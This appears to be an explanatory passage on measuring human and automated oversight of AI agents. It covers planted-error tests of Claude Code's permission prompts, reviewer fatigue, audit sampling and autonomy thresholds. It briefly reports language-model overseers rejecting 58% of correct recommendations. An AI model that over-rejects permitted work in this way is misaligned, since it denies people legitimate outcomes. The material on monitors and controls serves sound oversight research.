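Anthropic published a large planted-error test when it announced that an automated check would replace manual approval as the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

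The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, so readers can reconstruct the full table.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The comparison depends on the 806 commands on which the tester and the check disagreed. The 137 that both stopped and the 110 that both let through don't favour either. The gap in catch rates is (800 − 6) ÷ 1,053, or 75 percentage points. If the two were equally good, about 403 of the disagreements should fall on each side, so a split of 800 to 6 is far too lopsided to be chance.

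The table also helps to estimate how much a person would add to the check. The testers and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Those commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so multiplying the two miss rates would overstate the protection from using both. A person who knew that the check had already approved a command might also review it less carefully.

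Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who met it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the check's block rate stayed about the same. The testers' lower rate is consistent with fatigue or habit, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways.

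The result also helps to interpret the 97% approval rate for permission prompts in normal use, because it is evidence that many people would approve an unsafe command too. But users reject 39% of plans, so they may read plans more carefully, and a sensitivity measured on permission prompts shouldn't be applied to them.

The study has several limits. The vendor's testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting a company's database. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, or more confident that nothing bad could happen. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study doesn't measure how well people or the check detect subtle errors. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the check its default.

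The announcement doesn't report how often the check blocks safe commands, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic mentions that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the check works without slowing legitimate tasks. Like an override rate, this figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were useful.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison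 would be misleading if the flagging worked differently for the two groups.

### Separating discernment from readiness to object

A reviewer who catches few errors may be unable to tell wrong decisions from right ones, or may have suspicions but be reluctant to act on them. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each case arouses some degree of suspicion, which is higher on average for wrong decisions, and that the reviewer overrides when suspicion passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the two standard formulas, which in the refund desk's terms are:

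d′ = z(*s*) − z(*f*)

c = −½ × [z(*s*) + z(*f*)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(2%) is −2.05. The quantity d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures discernment and is 0 for someone who overrides right and wrong decisions equally often. The criterion, c, measures readiness to object, and a higher value means more reluctance. Researchers often call d′ "sensitivity", but it differs from reviewer sensitivity (*s*), which depends on both discernment and readiness to object.

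The attentive reviewer (*s* = 0.80, *f* = 0.02) has a d′ of 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9. The tired reviewer (*s* = 0.10, *f* = 0.004) has a d′ of about 1.4. The table adds a reluctant reviewer, who has the attentive reviewer's d′ but the tired reviewer's criterion, and a suspicious reviewer, who has the tired reviewer's d′ but objects far more readily. All four review the same 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong.

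| Reviewer | Errors caught | Right decisions overturned | d′ | c | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attentive | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 0.6 | 290 |
| Reluctant | 30% | 0.03% | 2.9 | 2.0 | about 350 |
| Tired | 10% | 0.4% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 488 |
| Suspicious | 75% | 25% | 1.4 | 0.0 | about 2,470 |

The suspicious reviewer catches almost as many errors as the attentive one, but overturns so many correct decisions that nearly five times as many end up wrong as with no review. The reluctant and tired reviewers both miss most errors, but they need different remedies. The shop could help the reluctant one by making overrides easier to record and less risky to the reviewer's reputation. That would not help the tired one, who would overturn more of both the wrong and the correct decisions.

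AI reviewers can also be suspicious in this sense. In one condition of *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models overseeing another system's recommendations rejected 99% of the wrong ones but also 58% of the correct ones. The study recorded whether a model that rejected a wrong recommendation named the rule that the recommendation broke. A shop can record the same thing for its planted errors, since a reviewer who overrides a wrong refusal for an irrelevant reason may only have been lucky.

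Without a false override rate, we can't tell whether the drop from 17% to 5% in the permission study reflects worse discernment or greater readiness to click "approve". If the testers refused safe commands as often as ordinary users refuse prompts, about 3% of the time, their overall d′ would be only about 0.8. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different people and commands.

The best level of readiness depends on how common errors are and what they cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a rule for it. A reviewer should override only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one, where

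β = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a mistaken override ÷ cost of a missed error)

When 95% of decisions are right and a missed error is as bad as a mistaken override, the best threshold (β) is 19. The attentive reviewer's threshold is only about 6. Raising it to 19 would reduce the share of errors caught from 80% to 67%, but the reviewer would overturn only 0.7% of correct decisions, and the number of wrong decisions left would fall from 290 to about 232. The present threshold would be right if a missed error were about 3.3 times as bad as a mistaken override. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar model and reaches the compatible conclusion that a bias towards accepting advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

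These calculations assume that reviewers' suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong decisions, which may not hold for real reviewers. Small tests also need an adjustment, because d′ becomes infinite if a reviewer catches every planted error. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

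People's readiness to override can change while their discernment stays the same. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied caseworkers in St. Louis who place homeless households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. The researchers reconstructed a standard assignment rule from past records and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers made more overrides on Mondays and early in the financial year, and they shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it had recently opened up. Staffing and intake schedules may explain the calendar pattern, but both patterns could occur without any change in how well the caseworkers judged cases.

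The order in which people see information can also change how much evidence they need before deciding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found similar overall accuracy across different ways of presenting AI help, but people who received a recommendation required less evidence. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

A reviewer can have a low d′ through no fault of their own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists poor interfaces and too little viewing time among the causes of missed warning signs, along with lapses in attention and training. If the refund agent's summary leaves out the photograph that disproves a claim, even an expert would miss the error. The shop can check for this by giving the planted cases to a rested expert who has plenty of time but sees only what the reviewer's screen shows.

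### Judging overrides by their results

Planted errors measure how reviewers respond to mistakes the shop already knows about. The shop can also judge reviewers' overrides of real decisions by what happened afterwards. When a decision has two possible answers and all errors are equally serious, overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. The attentive reviewer meets that condition, with 68% of overrides correct. Someone who overrode decisions at random would be right only about 5% of the time, which is the agent's error rate.

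Individual reviewers are harder to judge because each makes few overrides. If a reviewer is right in 20 of 30 overrides, their true accuracy could plausibly be from 49% to 81%, so the shop can't be confident that their overrides help. The shop also can't simply count correct overrides when the decision hides the outcome, as it does for refused refunds.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt with both problems in a study of 62 judges and 37,855 bail cases in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

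Judges may override the algorithm because they prefer to release more or fewer people in general, or because they disagree with it about who is risky. To isolate the disagreement, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 11 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated least risky would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

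Some of those 80 low-scoring defendants are in jail, so nobody can observe how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing figure from differences between judges. Within a shift, chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% would have missed court or been arrested if judges had released everyone.

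They repeated this for defendants below each risk-score cut-off. The algorithm would release just over 80% of defendants, and the estimate for that group was 13.8%. This is the algorithm's expected result at that release rate, and it can be compared with the results of judges who released the same share. The other cut-offs allowed the same comparison for stricter and more lenient judges.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and arrests by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Because individual judges' results were noisy, Angelova and colleagues corrected for chance and reported these shares instead of ranking judges.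 Still, the differences between judges persisted, with a correlation of 0.64 between their performance in the earlier and later halves of their cases after allowing for noise.

Judges' override rates did not predict the quality of their decisions. Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm for defendants with similar recorded facts, but they seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

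The method mainly assumes that the trend across judges extends to people whom most judges would detain. A more cautious version extends the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and allows for the best and worst cases beyond that. It still puts at least 87% of judges below the algorithm. Without random assignment, the data would have allowed any share from 0% to 98%. The method also assumes that judges' only legitimate goals are preventing missed court dates and new arrests. The law in that city limited judges to those goals, and the results were similar when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society. The results may not hold elsewhere, since in Dane County the judge did better than the score on some measures.

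### Where overrides seem to have helped

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an accidental version of the planted-error test. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a fault caused some of the score's inputs to wrongly read as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

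Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. The workers evidently used information that was not reflected in the faulty score.

Workers were less successful when the system wrongly flagged a case for mandatory investigation, because they needed a supervisor's approval to decline. They still investigated 57% of these cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the algorithm should have displayed, so workers could do well by agreeing with the corrected algorithm, even if they were no better than it at predicting harm.

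The evidence on college advisers is weaker. A randomised trial at Georgia State University assigned 520 students to intensive advising supported by automated risk alerts and 517 to ordinary advising. The programme raised the six-year graduation rate by 7%. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined the advisers' records to see whether the advisers' own judgement had contributed to the increase.

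Schechtman and colleagues compare students who look alike in the data available to an algorithm. If advisers' choice of whom to help is still related to how those students later fare, the advisers may have known something that the data lacked. Five of 20 types of help met this condition, and the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly well targeted by this measure. The advisers also wrote about students' money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances in their notes, which supports this interpretation.

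However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient for expert judgement. Help that worked equally well for any student could produce a link with later results even if the advisers had chosen students without special insight. The trial tested the whole programme rather than the advisers' departures from the alerts, and it found no significant benefit at any of the other ten institutions.

### Why overrides help in some settings and not in others

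Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that people intervened slightly less often when recommendations were least accurate. Their participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted American pupils' ranks in a mathematics test, on a scale of 0 to 100, from nine facts about each pupil. One group of 184 people received recommendations they could adjust. They changed 64% of the more accurate recommendations but only 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 points. The changes they made to this quarter were also smaller. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 for a group that had to accept the recommendations.

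The four-point gap may be partly due to chance features of the task, because there were only 20 pupils, about five of them with large errors. The participants' failure to find those errors is less surprising. They had the same nine facts as the statistical model, and nothing on the screen could have shown them when a pupil did much better or worse than those facts suggested.

The main difference from the child-welfare study is probably that its hotline workers had extra information. They had heard the caller and could look up the correct records behind a faulty score. The errors in the scores could also be found by checking, whereas a forecast can turn out wrong even if every input is right. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had been trained to decide without the score, so they knew how to read the records themselves. Workers hired after the score was introduced might not know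 how to do this.

The bail study suggests that extra information isn't enough. All the judges had facts that the algorithm didn't use, but most seem to have given weight to the wrong ones. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes. Sele and Chugunova's participants received no feedback on their predictions, so they couldn't learn which adjustments helped.

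The studies also set different standards. Angelova and colleagues measured whether judges outperformed a working algorithm, while the child-welfare workers only had to notice a broken one. The same people could notice a broken algorithm and still fail to outperform a working one. A company that keeps reviewers as a safeguard against malfunctions should therefore test them with planted malfunctions, such as a missing order history. If it expects them to improve on the agent's ordinary judgement, it has to compare their overrides with later results.

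Experts may also give an algorithm little weight. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment covering 19,545 college applications, which randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score that admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Officers who give the score this little weight won't pass on a model's arbitrary errors, but will also benefit little from the useful information in its scores.

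Overrides can also help one group while harming another. Lee and colleagues cite research in Allegheny County in which workers' judgement narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from 20% to 9%. They also cite a study of Kentucky in which judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher bail terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. An average over all cases would hide both effects, so evaluators need to measure override quality separately for each group that the decisions affect.

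A reviewer at the refund desk who sees only the agent's summary is in much the same position as the Zurich students. A reviewer who can also open the courier's tracking record may find errors that the agent could not detect. To learn whether that access is worthwhile, the shop can plant errors that only the tracking record reveals, open the record to reviewers on a random half of shifts, and compare *s* and *f* between shifts with and without access.

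## Auditing a sample and stating the uncertainty

To estimate how many real (not planted) mistakes the reviewer missed, the shop needs experts to decide a random sample of past requests again without seeing the agent's or the reviewer's decisions.

The sample has to include decisions that the reviewer accepted, because an audit of overrides alone counts only the errors that the reviewer caught. At the refund desk, such an audit would estimate the agent's error rate at 4% instead of 5% and the reviewer's sensitivity at 100%. With the tired reviewer and the worse agent, it would estimate the error rate at 1% instead of 10%.

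### The two-part audit

The shop samples overridden and accepted decisions separately, then scales each result up to the size of its group.

| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decisions | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |
| Audited | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Agent errors found | 136 (68%) | 6 (1%) | 142 |
| Estimated agent errors | 401 | 94 | 495 |

The estimated error rate is 4.95%, close to the true 5%. Dividing the 142 errors by the 800 audited decisions would give 18%, which is too high because the audit deliberately includes far more overrides than a random sample would.

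By the same figures, the reviewer caught an estimated 401 of 495 errors, a sensitivity (*s*) of about 81%. The other 189 overrides were mistakes, which gives a false override rate (*f*) of 2%. Those 189 mistakes and the 94 missed errors make 283 wrong decisions after review, or 2.8% of all decisions.

Splitting the audit also makes the estimate more precise. A sample of 800 decisions drawn from the whole queue gives a plausible range of 3.7% to 6.7% for the error rate. The two-part audit narrows this to about 4.3% to 6.1% because it fixes the share of overrides in the sample, where most of the errors are, instead of leaving it to chance.

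The experts' mistakes matter most among the accepted decisions. An expert who wrongly marks 1% of correct decisions as errors would report about six errors in 600 decisions even if the agent had made none. A second expert should therefore check every reported error and some of the decisions the first expert judged correct.

### How far off the estimate could be

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For *x* errors in *n* audited decisions, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

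(*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √[*x*(*n* − *x*) ÷ *n* + 0.96]) ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

Six errors in a sample of 600 accepted decisions give a 95% confidence interval of 0.46% to 2.16% for the error rate. Across all 9,410 accepted decisions, that is 43 to 204 missed errors. The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 19 to 169, which understates how many errors the reviewer may have missed.

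The reviewer caught about 90% of all errors if 43 got through, but about 66% if 204 did. Auditing 2,400 accepted decisions and finding 24 errors would narrow the range for missed errors to about 63 to 140. At five minutes per case, this larger audit takes 200 hours instead of 50, so four times the work roughly halves the uncertainty. If the shop would change its process only when more than 250 errors were getting through, the smaller audit is enough, because its whole range is below 250.

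### The rule of three

When an audit of *n* decisions finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. If the agent's error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A review phase in Utah's programme for automated prescription renewals covers 250 cases. If reviewers find no errors in them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Showing that an agent errs less than once in 10,000 decisions takes about 30,000 cases without an error, or about 47,000 if one error turns up.

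The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the agent will face later, and that the agent does not change.

### Driving to safety

The best-known version of this argument concerns self-driving cars. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they match that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

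Cars that do sometimes fail need much longer distances:

| What the driving has to establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

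The last row allows a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer and a 20% risk of missing a real improvement. Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect. By the same formula, showing that injuries are half as common as with human drivers takes about 16 million miles, a tenth of the distance needed to show a 20% improvement.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and also recommended simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) noted that 10,000 cars could cover the first distance in six weeks, and that widespread deployment "will be the true test".

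Large driving records now exist, but they are still too small to compare death rates reliably. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the 2013 US death rate, about three people would have died over that distance. Because that number is so small, Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for deaths.

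The evidence on injuries came sooner because the improvement was so large. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets, or about three instead of 58. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction could plausibly be from 85% to 99%. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on how it adjusts the human figures for location and unreported crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Over about 50 million driverless miles, the IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate of this second type was 4% higher than for human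 drivers. The researchers could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) considered the question open in January. It is still open for deaths and for other companies, but there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than human-driven cars.

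Waymo's record also combines many software releases, because splitting it by release would leave too few crashes to compare. The combined record can't show that the newest release is as safe as the average, so Waymo evaluates each release separately before using it. A shop that updates its refund agent every month has the same problem. Thirty thousand correct decisions spread over ten versions are good evidence about the latest version only if the updates changed the agent little.

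### Sampling where the harm is greatest

A random audit can miss rare but expensive errors. Suppose 410 of the 9,410 accepted decisions concern claims above $500. A random sample of 600 would include about 26 of them. Even if all 26 were correct, the error rate on large claims could be as high as 11%.

The shop could instead audit 200 large claims and 400 small ones. Each audited claim gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection, as with refused requests that the shop pays at random.

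| Accepted claims | Audited | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors | Severity of each | Weighted harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 410 large | 200 | 6 | 2.05 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 9,000 small | 400 | 4 | 22.5 | 90 | 0.25 | 23 |
| Total | 600 | 10 | | 102 | | 35 |

Large claims account for about 12% of the errors but 35% of the harm. This design makes the count of errors among small claims less precise. Four errors in a sample of 400 small claims could mean anywhere from about 35 to 229 errors among all the small claims.

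The sampling weight corrects for how the shop chose the cases, and the severity weight expresses how much an error matters. The severity weights are a judgement, and the ones in the table treat four small errors as equal to one large one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same severity scale as Lassiter and Bent's risk score, but leaves safety out of its overall reliability score. An average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

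A shop should likewise report serious errors separately, with their own upper limit, which is often high. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents five times on each of 26 simulated customer service tasks, some of which involved refunds. An agent with no serious violations in all 130 runs could still have a true violation rate of 2.3%. The rate could be even higher, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

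### Decisions that belong to one long task

One early mistake can affect many later decisions. Suppose the refund agent handles requests in sessions of ten and keeps notes as it goes. If it misreads the policy on the first request, it may get several later ones wrong for the same reason. Ten decisions from one session therefore give less information about its accuracy than ten from separate sessions.

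The intraclass correlation measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if decisions in the same session are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. The effective sample size is

number of decisions ÷ [1 + (decisions per session − 1) × intraclass correlation]

If the 600 audited decisions come from 60 whole sessions and the correlation within sessions is 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the audit is only as precise as one of about 214 independent decisions. The range for missed errors widens from 43–204 to roughly 27–324. The shop can avoid most of this loss of precision by drawing each decision from a different session.

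Ignoring how decisions are grouped into tasks is especially misleading when the sample contains no errors. If 250 correct decisions come from 25 long tasks, and each task tends to go entirely right or entirely wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is about 11%, not the 1.2% calculated by treating the decisions as independent. A single coding task may involve hundreds of dependent steps, so evaluators of coding agents should usually count tasks rather than decisions.

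### When the same task gives different results

An agent may also decide the same case differently on another run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. They ran each setup ten times, and the gap between its best and worst overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be due to chance. Scores still varied at temperature zero, the setting at which a model picks its words least randomly.

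One of these agents solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.5% all five times. The agent therefore solved some problems reliably and others only by luck, which its average score doesn't show.

Those experiments used open-weight models that are now well behind the best. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and still found only modest consistency. Their measure gives each task a score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Smaller models were often at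 least as consistent as larger ones. An agent that refused every refund would be perfectly consistent, even when the refusals were wrong.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, studied how many runs a fair comparison needs. They had a coding agent find and operate specialised scientific models, and varied its instructions, time limit and underlying model, among other settings. In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished some of its five runs but not others.

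Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%. The first share is an intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also uses to measure inconsistency between runs, so a single run has a reliability of 0.46. By the standard formula, averaging five runs raises this to about 0.81, and Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs. The number will differ for other work, since the share of configurations with mixed results ranged from 18% to 72% across their four tasks.

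An audit of past decisions can estimate the average error rate without repeated runs, because thousands of real decisions already include the variation between runs. Repeats are useful when the shop compares two versions of the agent on a small test set, and they take little extra work once experts have supplied the answers. They also detect unfairness between customers. If the agent approves the same refund request in three of five runs, the customer's refund depends partly on luck.

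### Correcting an automated grader

A language model can grade all 10,000 decisions cheaply, but its mistakes distort the measured error rate. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct decisions and rejects 80% of wrong ones. It will reject 475 of the 9,500 correct decisions and 400 of the 500 wrong ones, so the agent's error rate will appear to be 8.75% when it is actually 5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

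true accuracy = (share accepted + share of wrong decisions rejected − 1) ÷ (share of correct decisions accepted + share of wrong decisions rejected − 1)

Here that is (0.9125 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.95, the true accuracy. In practice, the shop has to estimate the grader's two rates from decisions that experts have also judged, and the confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. With 100 correct and 100 wrong decisions for calibration, the corrected accuracy has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. If experts instead judged 200 random decisions, without any grader, the margin would be about three points.

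Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the grader's result on all decisions and adjusts it by the average difference between the grader and the experts on a random sample. If the grader rejects 9% of the sample and the experts reject 5%, the shop subtracts four points from the grader's overall rejection rate of 8.75% and gets 4.75%. The basic form of this method doesn't help here either, because the grader disagrees with the experts on 5.75% of decisions, which makes its mistakes more common than the agent's. A grader that accepted 99% of correct decisions and rejected 90% of wrong ones would disagree with the experts on only about 1.5%, and the interval would be a little over half as wide as with the experts' sample alone.

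Leaving the bias uncorrected is worse than either method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared chatbots and found that uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value when the grader's bias was substantial. Grading more decisions doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that these corrections become unstable with small calibration sets, and that using one calibration for different models can give misleading results. For example, if a new version of the refund agent explains its wrong decisions more persuasively, the grader may reject fewer of them, and the old calibration would make the new version look better than it is. Lee and colleagues' correction stays valid if the share of wrong decisions changes, but only while the grader's two rates stay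 the same.

Even a mediocre grader can help choose cases for the experts. The shop can audit the grader's rejections heavily, as it does overrides, and also draw a random sample of the decisions that both the reviewer and the grader accepted.

### Looking at the data more than once

A 95% interval has its stated coverage when the data are analyzed once, at a planned point. Suppose the shop tests all the decisions so far after every 1,000 new ones, to see whether the error rate has moved from 5%. If it uses the usual 5% significance level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests is about 19%.

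The shop can allow for this by planning the number of looks and dividing the 5% among them. With five looks at 1% each, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, so after 250 cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.8% instead of 1.2%. Statisticians have also developed intervals that remain valid however often someone looks, but these are wider.

Restarting the count after every error is a more serious form of the same mistake. Suppose an agent must make 250 decisions in a row without an error before it can work unsupervised. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time has a 0.6% chance of doing this on its first attempt. If the count restarts after each error, the same agent has about a 70% chance of producing such a streak within 10,000 decisions. A restart is reasonable if the developer has changed the agent since the error, but auditors should report how many attempts came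 before the successful one.

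## Deciding when to raise or lower the level of autonomy

Before a shop sees data on how its AI refund agent performs, it should decide which results would justify less human supervision and which would bring that supervision back. Otherwise, a manager who wants to save on wages can usually find some figure that seems to justify less supervision.

### From a silent trial to a sampled audit

A cautious organization can reduce supervision in four steps. First, in a silent trial, employees continue to decide every request while the agent decides the same requests, but nobody acts on its answers. Next, a reviewer must approve each of the agent's decisions before it takes effect. Then the decisions take effect immediately, and the reviewer checks all of them afterwards. Finally, experts check only a random sample.

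The table gives thresholds the shop might choose. A result passes only if the unfavourable end of its confidence interval meets the threshold.

| Step | Evidence required | Threshold for moving on | Trigger for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Separate answers from the agent and employees on 1,000 requests, scored against a panel's | Agent's error rate at most 3 points above the employees' | Failure sends the agent back to its developer |
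| Approval of every decision | Two-part audit of 800 decisions; 100 planted errors | Agent's error rate below 6.5%; reviewer sensitivity above 70%; under 2% of accepted claims over $500 wrong | Override rate outside 4.4–7.4% two weeks running |
| Review of every decision afterwards | Inspection of goods from 2,000 approved requests | False claims below 3% | A failed test of the stop switch, or any serious error |
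| Sampled audit | 50 random decisions a week | None, as this is the last step | 36 or more errors in the latest 500 |

The refund agent passes the silent trial because its error rate is plausibly no more than 2.4 points above an employee's. A silent trial is also a blind comparison, but it can't show how reviewers or customers will respond to the agent. It suits single decisions better than long tasks. For example, a coding agent that can't change files can't build on its earlier work, so it needs a separate copy of the project to work in.

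The audit at the approval step put the agent's error rate between 4.3% and 6.1% and the reviewer's sensitivity at 71% or more. The reviewer's sensitivity matters because the shop will rely on the same reviewer if it has to lower the agent's autonomy again. Claims above $500 do not qualify for more autonomy, because experts found six errors in the 200 they audited and the true error rate could be as high as 6.4%. The shop should therefore keep compulsory approval for these claims and move only the smaller ones to the next step.

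Reviewing afterwards can correct a wrong refusal, because the shop can still pay the customer, but the shop may not be able to recover money it has already paid out. If approvals are final, checking them afterwards provides information but corrects nothing, so the attentive reviewer leaves 274 wrong decisions in 10,000, the same number as when reviewing only refusals. Collecting 2,000 results from these checks also takes about 11 weeks, at 900 approvals a week and up to 60 days for each inspection.

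Auditing only a sample of decisions saves labour but delays the discovery of faults. Suppose an update doubles the agent's error rate from 5% to 10%. A limit of 36 errors in 500 audited decisions would almost always detect the change, and the chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed would be about 2%. But at 50 audits a week, collecting 500 decisions takes ten weeks, during which the faulty agent makes about 500 extra errors. If the attentive reviewer must approve every decision, the override rate would probably reveal the same fault within a week. A shop that audits only a sample should therefore audit more decisions after every update.

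### When review is worth its cost

Reviewing all 10,000 refund requests at $2 each costs $20,000. The attentive reviewer corrects 400 errors and introduces 190, which removes 210 on balance. Review therefore pays for itself if an error costs more than $20,000 ÷ 210, or about $95. In general,

break-even cost of an error = cost of one review ÷ [*e·s* − (1 − *e*)·*f*]

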